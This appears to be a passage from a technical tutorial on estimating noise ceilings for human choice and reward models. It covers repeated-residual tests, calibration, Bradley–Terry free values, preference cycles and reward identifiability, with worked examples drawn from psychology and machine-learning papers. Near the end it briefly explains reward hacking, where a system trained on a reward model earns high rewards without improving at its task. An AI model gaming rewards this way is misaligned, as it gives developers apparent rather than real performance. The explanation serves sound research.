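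The real data came from 54 people aged 14 to 24 who did the task three times over about 18 months. The hybrid model predicted people with lower IQ scores somewhat less well. Ger and colleagues asked whether these participants made noisier choices or used strategies that the model left out. After training on data from 515 other people, the network predicted choices better than the hybrid model on average, but its advantage did not vary reliably with IQ. The best length of training was also shorter for people with lower scores. The researchers provisionally concluded that people with lower scores made noisier choices.

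The network's average advantage is more direct evidence about the ceiling. If the scores in the regression are session totals, as the formula defines them, the network gained about 19 nats per session, or 0.13 nats per choice. Part of that gain may come from the network's additional data rather than an error in the hybrid model's theory, because the network learned from hundreds of other people while the researchers fitted the hybrid model's seven parameters to each person separately. A hybrid model that also learned from the other 515 people would be a fairer comparison.

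### What the reviewers objected to

The published reviews of Ger and colleagues' paper focus on whether the network reaches the ceiling. One reviewer pointed out that the network fell short of the true model for some simulated players. Recurrent networks have difficulty learning rules that depend on events many trials ago. A person could follow such a rule precisely, and the analyst would mistake her for a noisy chooser. The researchers agreed and added a warning against equating the network's performance with that of the true process. They also replied that a large improvement by the network is easier to interpret than no improvement.

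The other reviewer thought the simulations were too easy, since two of the three types behaved very differently from real people. An analyst could have spotted the problem by simulating choices from the fitted theory and comparing them with the data, which would also show what the theory was missing. The researchers accepted that a network cannot replace such checks, but argued that the checks do not show how accurate a theory should be.

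This reviewer also doubted that the method had detected a wrong theory using data on real behaviour, since the main result was that there was no difference across IQ scores. The researchers answered that the network had improved predictions throughout the sample. The reviewer gave this little weight because the researchers had not investigated what the hybrid model was missing. That is a fair criticism of the study as psychology, but a reliable improvement would still show that some of the error was reducible, even if nobody knew its source.

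The reviews also raise two practical problems. Few laboratories have 500 extra participants for pretraining, and the length of training depends on more than noise. The researchers conceded that the method needs large datasets. In a further analysis, they found that a simulated player's learning rate also affected the best length of training, although noise had the strongest association with it. They also noted that people may have changed strategy in the months between sessions. This would lower the network's score and look like noise, just as changing preferences lower a repeat rate.

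### Larger datasets

With enough problems, a flexible predictor can estimate choice probabilities better than the observed shares do. A share based on 15 people typically misses a true probability of 0.6 by about 13 percentage points. A network trained on thousands of similar problems that is usually within 10 points would estimate the true probability better, even for a problem in its training data. *Scaling up psychology via scientific regret minimization* makes this argument and applies it to part of a dataset of about 40 million moral decisions.

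In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) applied machine learning to what was then the largest experiment on risky choice. They built theories of choice into neural networks and let the data determine the parts that each theory left open. This method recovered several historical discoveries, showed that existing theories could be improved, and produced a more accurate model that people can still interpret.

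That conclusion seems to contradict Sifar and Srivastava, who found that newer models of gambles hardly improved on expected value. But with 60 problems and small groups of respondents, they could not have detected a modest improvement. The conclusion also differs from the finding that prospect theory is 92% complete, but that figure is for valuations of 50 lotteries with two outcomes each. A theory can be nearly complete on those and still miss structure in a wider range of choices.

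Board games have far more situations than any experiment on gambles. In 4-in-a-row, every game begins with the same empty board, so a lookup table would give an excellent estimate of the ceiling for the first move, but many later positions are too rare for this to work. *Improving a model of human planning via large-scale data* trained networks on 10,874,547 games of 4-in-a-row and compared them with a model in which players search a few moves ahead and evaluate the resulting positions. The comparison suggested improvements to the planning model. The researchers later added three extensions, including a bias in the opening and changes to how the model plans the endgame.

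### Models trained on many experiments

Researchers have recently extended this approach to many tasks at once. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* introduces Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on descriptions of 160 psychology experiments. The dataset, Psych-101, contains more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. Centaur predicted the choices of held-out participants better than existing cognitive models did.

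An earlier version of that work, *Centaur* (2024), compares the model with estimated noise ceilings, which it substantially exceeded. This was possible because Centaur also received the participant's previous choices, while standard ceilings treat each response as independent of the earlier ones.

When the researchers had Centaur predict each response without seeing earlier ones, it reached about half the estimated ceiling, similar to specialised cognitive models. This comparison is fairer, and it suggests that a lot of structure remains to be captured. But some of the shortfall might come from the unfamiliar format, because Centaur had learned to predict choices in the context of earlier ones.

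*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes fourteen language models, with 135 million to 14 billion parameters, trained on Psych-101 to test whether larger models predict better. Size did not limit predictions on the kinds of experiments in the training data, but larger models transferred better to new ones. The paper proposes using the smaller models to estimate the noise ceiling for each type of experiment.

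The lack of improvement with language model size resembles the flattening of a lookup table's error, but is weaker evidence of a ceiling. A lookup table's error must converge to the irreducible error as data accumulate, whereas language models trained on the same written records may all stop improving at the same point because they share a limitation, such as difficulty with long histories. Their best held-out score is only a lower bound on the ceiling. Where repeats are available, comparing this score with the range of ceilings that the repeat rate allows would show how much room for improvement might remain.

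Critics have mostly questioned whether Centaur is a theory of the mind. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) disputes the inference that a model that reproduces human behaviour shares the processes behind it, and argues that researchers must examine the training data carefully before interpreting a fine-tuned model's performance. The first objection doesn't affect Centaur's use as a ceiling estimate, because a benchmark does not have to work the way people do. The point about training data applies whether Centaur is used as a theory or as a ceiling estimate. If a model's training data included the test participants' answers, perhaps from a public dataset, its score may exceed what any predictor without those answers could achieve, and it no longer gives a lower bound on the ceiling.

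## Telling a reward model near its ceiling from one that misses structure

A reward model can reach the accuracy ceiling while getting the strength of some preferences badly wrong. A model of the person in the running example could do this by having the right probabilities for clear and even problems but swapping the probabilities for the two kinds in between.

| Kind of problem | True probability of A | Model's prediction | Extra squared error | Extra log loss |
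|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Fairly clear | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.092 |
| Close | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.105 |
| Even | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.7125 | 0.7125 | 0.02 | 0.049 |

The model predicts 71.25% of her choices correctly, the most any predictor could achieve from the problem alone, because it favours A on the same problems as a perfect model. But its log loss is 0.565 nats, compared with 0.516 for the perfect model, so it achieves only 72% of the possible improvement over a coin flip.

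The bounds on log loss would reveal this fault only in a large dataset. The model's log loss of 0.565 nats is above the upper bound of 0.533, but with 1,000 problems shown twice, allowing for sampling error raises that bound to 0.567. A more sensitive test compares the model's predictions with both answers to each repeated problem.

### The repeated-residual test

As noted earlier, averaging $(y_1-q)(y_2-q)$ over repeated problems estimates the reducible squared error. Each factor is a residual, the answer minus the prediction. To see why the product works, write the two answers as $y_1 = p + e_1$ and $y_2 = p + e_2$, where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are random departures from the true probability *p*. Then

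$$(y_1-q)(y_2-q) = (p-q)^2 + (p-q)(e_1+e_2) + e_1e_2$$

The departures average zero, so the middle term does too. If the two answers are independent, $e_1e_2$ also averages zero, which leaves $(p-q)^2$, the reducible squared error. An error in the prediction shifts both residuals the same way, while her random variation shifts them independently.

For the faulty model, the products average 0.02. The expected square of the product on any one problem is $[p(1-p)+(p-q)^2]^2$, which gives the products a standard deviation of 0.213. With about 450 repeated pairs, the standard error is 0.01, and a 95% interval would exclude zero only about half the time. Roughly 900 pairs would raise that chance to 80%.

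The product also equals the model's average squared error on the two answers minus $(y_1-y_2)^2/2$, where $(y_1-y_2)^2$ is 1 when the answers differ and 0 when they match. The test therefore subtracts the irreducible error, (1 − *c*)/2, as before, but does so pair by pair. Using the same answers to estimate both errors cancels some of the noise. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error is 0.0067, compared with 0.0099 if the analyst measures the model's squared error on 1,000 other choices.

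The model must not have learned from either answer. If it had memorised her first answers, every first residual would be zero, so every product would be zero and the model would appear perfect.

The analyst must also decide whether to pair answers from the same person or from different people. Suppose, as before, that half of people choose A with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.5, and that a model predicts 0.7 for everyone. The model's errors on two answers from the same person have an average product of 0.04, which is how much knowing who is choosing would reduce the mean squared error. For answers from two people drawn at random, the average product is zero.

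### Related tests on paired labels

*Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (Mimori, Sasada and colleagues, 2020) derives an equivalent test for medical images labelled by several specialists. The test takes the squared gap between a model's prediction and the observed share of labels, then subtracts an estimate of the noise in that share. With two labels per image, the result equals the product of the two labels' residuals for each possible diagnosis.

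The subtraction matters most when there are few labels. In a simulation, Mimori and colleagues drew the true probabilities evenly from 0 to 1 and tested a predictor that output exactly those probabilities. Its reducible error was therefore zero, but the uncorrected gap can be calculated to average 0.083 with two labels per image. Their corrected estimates were much closer to zero.

*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) uses the product to check a model's estimates of its own error. They divide each product by the model's estimated squared error for that problem. The results should average 1 if the estimates are right on average. They use the upper confidence limit of this average to calculate an interval around each prediction, without assuming anything about how the true probabilities depend on the problem. These intervals are wide because an average gives little information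 about any single problem. If the estimated squared error is 0.02 for every problem, a 95% interval extends at least 0.63 on either side of the prediction.

Disagreement between several models is a poor substitute for paired answers. Johnson and colleagues tested this on photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people, so the true share of people who would choose each label was nearly known. The table compares the actual squared error, summed over the possible labels, with two estimates of it. In the harder version, the researchers scrambled the centre of each picture and made the labels more variable.

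| Method | Estimated error, original | Actual error, original | Estimated error, harder | Actual error, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Best network trained on pairs of labels | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The eight networks shared the same faults, so they agreed with each other even where they were wrong.

Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, use two sets of drawings to illustrate what a second label for each drawing adds. In one set, every drawing looks equally like a vase and two faces. The other mixes clear vases with clear faces, which a classifier can't tell apart. The classifier gives "vase" a probability of one half for every drawing, and half of the labels in each set are "vase". But two labels for the same drawing match only half the time in the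 ambiguous set and always match in the clear one. With "vase" coded as 1 and "faces" as 0, the product of the two labels' differences from one half therefore averages zero in the first set and 0.25 in the second.

With only one label per item, an analyst cannot make this comparison without assumptions about the data. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) shows that training on single labels amounts to training on pairs in which the second label copies the first, so only the total error can be estimated. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) shows that as the number of independent labels per item grows, an analyst can go beyond the average gap and check more detailed predictions about how the true probabilities vary.

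Neuroscientists face the same problem when they predict recordings from neurons. In *The unbiased estimation of the fraction of variance explained by a model*, Pospisil and Bair (2021) point out that variation between trials can make a perfect model of a neuron look poor, and that some corrections substantially overstate the fit. A formula in *Neurons in the thalamic reticular nucleus* subtracts noise variance estimated from repeated trials and also corrects for the number of model parameters. The residual product doesn't correct for the number of parameters, which is another reason to fix the predictions beforehand.

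### When repeats are correlated

If the two answers are correlated for reasons other than the problem, $e_1e_2$ no longer averages zero, and the test adds their covariance to the reducible error. Suppose the person in the running example copies her first answer on one repeat in five. The covariance is then a fifth of *p*(1 − *p*), which averages 0.035. A perfect model would appear to have 0.035 of reducible error, which is more than the faulty model really has. The faulty model would appear to have 0.055.

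Moods have a similar effect. In the earlier example, where her mood shifts her choices on close problems, same-day repeats add 0.04 on those problems and 0.01 overall. Only a model with information about her mood can reduce that error.

Changing preferences and deliberate alternation can hide a fault in the model. If a person's probability of choosing A moves from 0.8 to 0.6 and the model predicts 0.7 both times, the expected product of the two prediction errors is −0.01. If she always gives two As and one B in random order, the average product is −0.11 even when the model correctly predicts two thirds. The average product is meant to estimate a squared error, which cannot be negative, so an average reliably below zero means that her answers were not independent or that her preferences changed.

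Memory and moods can therefore make a good model appear to miss structure, but they can't make a faulty model look perfect. A result near zero is persuasive evidence that the model is near its ceiling, even when participants may have remembered some answers, unless changing preferences happened to cancel the effect.

With more than two rounds, an analyst can directly check the assumptions that the rounds are independent and preferences are stable. Birnbaum proposed two statistics based on how many answers change between each pair of rounds. The first measures whether more answers change when the rounds are further apart, and the second measures whether the number of changes varies across pairs more than chance would allow. Shuffling the order of the answers shows what values to expect if both assumptions hold.

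The assumptions fail in some experiments. In *Risky decision making*, participants sometimes chose a gamble that was worse than the alternative in some respect and better in none. These choices became much rarer over time, and answers to repeated problems were not independent.

### Locating the fault

Once the test shows reducible error, a natural first step is to split the residuals by kind of problem. The faulty model's average prediction equals her overall share of A choices, so its residuals average zero across all problems. But they average +0.20 on fairly clear problems and −0.20 on close ones. With 100 answers to each kind, these averages are five and four standard errors from zero, respectively.

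This step doesn't require repeats, and 400 single choices are more informative here than 450 repeated pairs. But it works only if the analyst chooses a grouping that matches the fault. If a model's predictions were too high on half of the close problems and too low on the other half, the average residual for close problems could be zero. The repeated-residual test would still detect the error because squaring removes the sign. That test's main advantage is that it can detect faults nobody anticipated.

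Another check is whether people repeat the choices the model got wrong. A perfect model always predicts the likelier option, so whenever it is wrong, the person chose an option with a probability of one half or less. They should therefore repeat no more than half of these choices. In the running example, the person would repeat 39% of them.

The figure is also 39% for the faulty model, which favours the right options and is wrong only about how strongly she prefers them. If a model instead favoured B on every clear problem, she would repeat 66% of the choices it got wrong. This check therefore detects wrong rankings but can miss wrong probabilities.

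Alvarez and Konkle's *Decision-margin consistency* provides the data for such a check in perception. In their study, 45 people saw degraded images twice and chose the object's category from 16 options. They were right 80% of the time. The kappa for whether answers were right was 0.54 between a person's two attempts and 0.31 between different people. If everyone had the same accuracy, a person who got an image wrong would get it wrong again 63% of the time, and someone else would get it wrong 45% of the time.

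A model that always predicted a correct answer would match 80% of these responses, but the 63% shows that there are images a given person usually gets wrong. A model told who was answering could learn to predict some of these mistakes. The 45% is below one half, so it doesn't show that a model without that information could do the same.

Alvarez and Konkle attribute up to 69% of the variance in single responses to noise, but like Sifar and Srivastava, they square the retest correlation, which was 0.55 in their data. Without the squaring, noise accounts for about 45%, which leaves more for a model to explain. When they compared average difficulty instead of single responses, people agreed with each other substantially more, but vision models agreed with people only slightly more. Noise therefore doesn't explain most of the mismatch between those models and people.

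Next, the analyst rescales the predictions to test whether only the noise level is wrong. This means multiplying every difference in value by one factor, chosen on separate data to minimise log loss. Machine learning researchers call this temperature scaling. It leaves accuracy unchanged because it doesn't change which option has the higher predicted probability.

The table applies rescaling to three models of the running example. All three have the maximum accuracy of 71.25%.

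| Fault | Log loss above the ceiling | After rescaling | Reducible squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly clear and close problems swapped | 0.049 | 0.044 | 0.020 |
| Every difference in value doubled | 0.058 | 0 | 0.008 |
| Prediction of 0.70 on both fairly clear and close problems | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.005 |

The model with doubled differences has the highest log loss, but its values are wrong only in scale. A single scaling factor corrects them, so the analyst should change the noise level and keep the reward. Rescaling removes only about a tenth of the swapped model's loss, which suggests that its values are wrong in more than scale.

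The model that predicts 0.70 for both kinds is perfectly calibrated, since she chooses A on 70% of those problems overall. Mimori and colleagues describe how reducible error splits into calibration loss, which an analyst could remove by relabelling the predictions, and grouping loss, which arises because the model treats different problems alike. A calibration check would detect the swapped model's error, since she picks A 80% of the time when it predicts 0.60, but it would miss grouping loss. The repeated-residual test detects both, but the average product here is so small that an analyst would need about 6,200 pairs to put it two standard errors above zero.

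### Using a flexible predictor to find missing features

Sorting problems into kinds requires some idea of what the model has missed, and a flexible predictor can help find this when the dataset is large. *Scaling up psychology via scientific regret minimization* does this with the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decide whom a driverless car should kill. It uses about 15 million decisions in which the car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians.

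They started with a reward model with 22 parameters. It assigned a value to each of 20 kinds of character, added up the values on each side, and included penalties for swerving and for pedestrians who crossed illegally. They also trained a neural network with more than 3,000 parameters on the same kind of information. The network was more accurate, so the reward model had reducible error.

Analysts usually look for missing features in the cases where a model is furthest from the data. In a large dataset, many of these cases are extreme because of noise, so the researchers looked instead for the largest gaps between the reward model and the network. These gaps are a better guide to missing features if the network's own errors are smaller than the noise in the data. The researchers assumed this was true once the network outperformed the reward model, which is only a rough criterion. With repeated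 choices, an analyst could check this by measuring the network's reducible error.

The reward model's largest error was on a dilemma in which 99.4% of 649 respondents chose to kill four people instead of a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, only 11–26% chose to kill the people. The researchers attribute this error to noise, but 649 independent answers could not deviate that much by chance. A recording error or repeated entries from a few people seems more likely. Comparing the dilemma with similar ones revealed the problem, which repeated choices might not have done.

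The largest gaps between the reward model's predictions and the network's were more useful. Many involved a person crossing illegally and an animal crossing legally. Most respondents saved the person, but the reward model predicted that they would save the animal, because its penalties for swerving and illegal crossing outweighed the difference in value. The researchers added a separate preference for saving people over animals, then repeated the process.

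| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original reward model | 75.6% |
| After adding contrasts such as people against animals | 76.0% |
| After adding more contrasts | 76.4% |
| After adding combinations of two features | 76.4% |
| After adding combinations of three features | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Lookup table scored on its own data | 80.4% |

The final reward model and the network may be missing the same structure, even though the reward model matches the network's accuracy and has readable features. The lookup table doesn't show that 3.6 points remain to be gained, because the researchers scored it on the same answers they used to build it.

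New experiments supported several of the features. In all 18 comparisons where people chose between saving a human and a dog, they saved criminals 11–28% less often than other humans. Another experiment tested whether people excuse children who cross illegally more readily when no adult is with them. Three of the four predicted differences were statistically significant, as was one of the eight comparisons in which the researchers predicted no difference.

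Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, used a similar approach on over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 two-player games. A neural network predicted people's choices better than leading theories did. The researchers then modified the network to make it interpretable, and their results suggested that how well people respond to others and reason about them depends on the game's complexity.

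### Giving every option its own value

A reward model may miss structure because it lacks the right features, or because no assignment of values to options could reproduce the choices. To separate these causes, the analyst can fit a model that ignores features and gives every option its own free value. With the logit choice rule, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

Suppose a feature-based reward model has a held-out log loss of 0.58 nats, a model that fits a free value to each option has a loss of 0.53, and the noise ceiling is 0.52. Better features could then reduce the loss by up to 0.05, and only the remaining 0.01 is out of reach for any model that gives each option a single value. If the free-value model had a loss of 0.57 instead, better features could reduce the loss by only 0.01, so adding them would be mostly wasted effort.

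This benchmark requires options that appear in several different pairs. If each option appeared in only one pair, free values could match any set of probabilities. Ten options form 45 pairs but have only nine free differences in value, so the model makes testable predictions. Each option also needs enough choices, or the free values will fit noise and do worse on held-out data than a model with features.

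A cycle is the clearest example of missed structure. Suppose a person chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each 80% of the time. A predictor that stores the favourite for each pair is right 80% of the time. Any ranking of the three options reverses at least one pair, so its accuracy is at most (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.2)/3, or 60%.

Fitting a free value for each option by maximum likelihood does even worse. Each option wins half of its choices, so the fitted values are all equal and the model predicts one half for every pair. Its log loss is 0.693 nats, compared with an irreducible 0.500, and its accuracy is 50%. Adding features could not help, because any reward computed from them still gives each option a single value.

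*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states the general condition. An exact reward exists under the logit rule only if the log odds of choosing A over B, B over C, and so on back to A add up to zero for every such loop. In the cycle above, they add up to 3 log 4, or 4.16.

A person can violate this condition without having cyclic preferences. Suppose she firmly ranks A above B and B above C, but lapses in attention make her choose the worse option on 20% of trials for every pair. The logit rule cannot reproduce this, because if A beats B and B beats C 80% of the time, A must beat C 94% of the time. When each option's value is fitted freely, the best fit predicts 72.5% for neighbouring options and 87.5% for A over C. These predictions reach the accuracy ceiling but fall short of the log-likelihood ceiling by 0.017 nats per choice on average.

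Here the choice rule is at fault, and adding a fixed lapse rate would fix it. A gap between free values and the ceiling therefore shows that the values and the logit rule together are inadequate, so the analyst should try other choice rules before concluding that no reward scale exists.

*The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) separates the log odds into a part that comes from differences in value and a part that runs around cycles. For three options, subtracting a third of the loop's total from each pair's log odds leaves the value part. In the example with lapses, the value part predicts 71.6% for neighbouring options, compared with 72.5% from the fitted values. The paper warns that fitting ordinary free values to cyclic data distorts the ranking, and that balanced experimental designs do not reliably prevent this when the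 data are choices.

### Are cyclic preferences common?

People often give cyclic answers by accident. The person with lapses gives cyclic answers to the three pairs 16% of the time, though her ranking never changes. Asking the same pairs again can show whether a cycle is real. After giving a cycle, she gives the same one in the next round only 11% of the time, compared with 50% for the person whose preferences are truly cyclic.

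True-and-error modelling uses repeats in a similar way. *Testing the Generalizability of the Priority Heuristic to Two-Stage Decision Making Tasks* explains that the method treats each answer as either the person's true preference or an error, and assumes that errors are independent and that preferences stay the same over short periods. *Risky decision making* applied the method to gambles and found very few people, if any, with truly cyclic preferences.

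*Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* reaches a similar result for art, brands and gambles. Participants made each of ten choices per category 15 times. People with this damage chose variably, but a probabilistic model without cycles fit the choices of all of them and of most other participants. So if a model that fits a free value to each option falls short of the noise ceiling for one person's choices between simple options, the gap is more likely to come from the choice rule or changing preferences than from truly cyclic preferences.

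Pooled data can contain a preference cycle even when no individual's preferences do. Suppose a third of people rank the options A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A single reward for everyone achieves at most 56% accuracy, compared with 67% for the best model that predicts each pair separately and 100% for a model that knows each person's ranking.

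*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of preference learning for language models, lists cycles and differences between annotators as violations of the Bradley–Terry model. It also reports that identifying hidden types of annotator requires rankings of three or more answers, not just comparisons of two. But a single ranking cannot contain a cycle, so data like InstructGPT's can show cycles between annotators, though not within one annotator's ranking. For cases where cycles matter, *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) proposes a more general preference model that does not force the answers into a single order.

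### Different rewards behind the same choices

A model can reach the ceiling, pass the repeated-residual test and match the free values but still have the wrong reward. Suppose every scenic road in a dataset of journeys is also hilly, and travellers choose such a road over a plain, flat one 73% of the time. One reward model gives scenery a value of 2 and hills a value of −1. Another gives scenery a value of 1 and hills a value of 0. Both predict 73% for every such choice, so no number of repeats on these roads could distinguish them.

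Their predictions differ once a flat, scenic road opens. The first model predicts that travellers will choose it over a plain, flat one 88% of the time, while the second still predicts 73%. For a hilly road without scenery, the predictions are 27% and 50%, respectively. The ceiling measured on the original roads can't be used to determine which model is right.

The choices may also reflect something other than what people value on reflection. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* considers people who pay only partial attention to the differences between answers and otherwise follow defaults, such as preferring concise answers or familiar formats. It shows that, without further restrictions, many combinations of reward, attention and defaults fit the same choices.

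For example, suppose an annotator values answer B 1 unit more than answer A, but limited attention shrinks this difference to 0.4, and a habit of favouring short answers adds 1 unit in favour of A. The net difference is 0.6 in favour of A, so she picks A 65% of the time. A reward model fitted to her choices can match this rate exactly, and it will rank A above B. If she later reads both answers carefully and sets the habit aside, she will pick B 73% of the time. The model's prediction, which was at the ceiling for her hurried choices, will then be wrong for most of her careful ones.

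This matters most when a developer uses a reward model to train another system, because training searches for answers with high rewards, including answers unlike any in the comparison data. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) separates the question of what makes a good reward model from whether the Bradley–Terry model fits. It notes that a system can earn high rewards without performing better at its task, which researchers call reward hacking.

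To distinguish rewards that fit equally well, an analyst needs new problems for which their predictions differ, like the sentence pairs that Golan and colleagues selected to separate language models. For the travellers, these problems would involve flat, scenic roads and hilly, plain ones. The analyst should also present each new problem twice, since the new problems have their own repeat rate and therefore their own ceiling. If it is unclear whether people paid attention, the analyst should also vary the time they have to choose, or the length of the answers while keeping their content the same.
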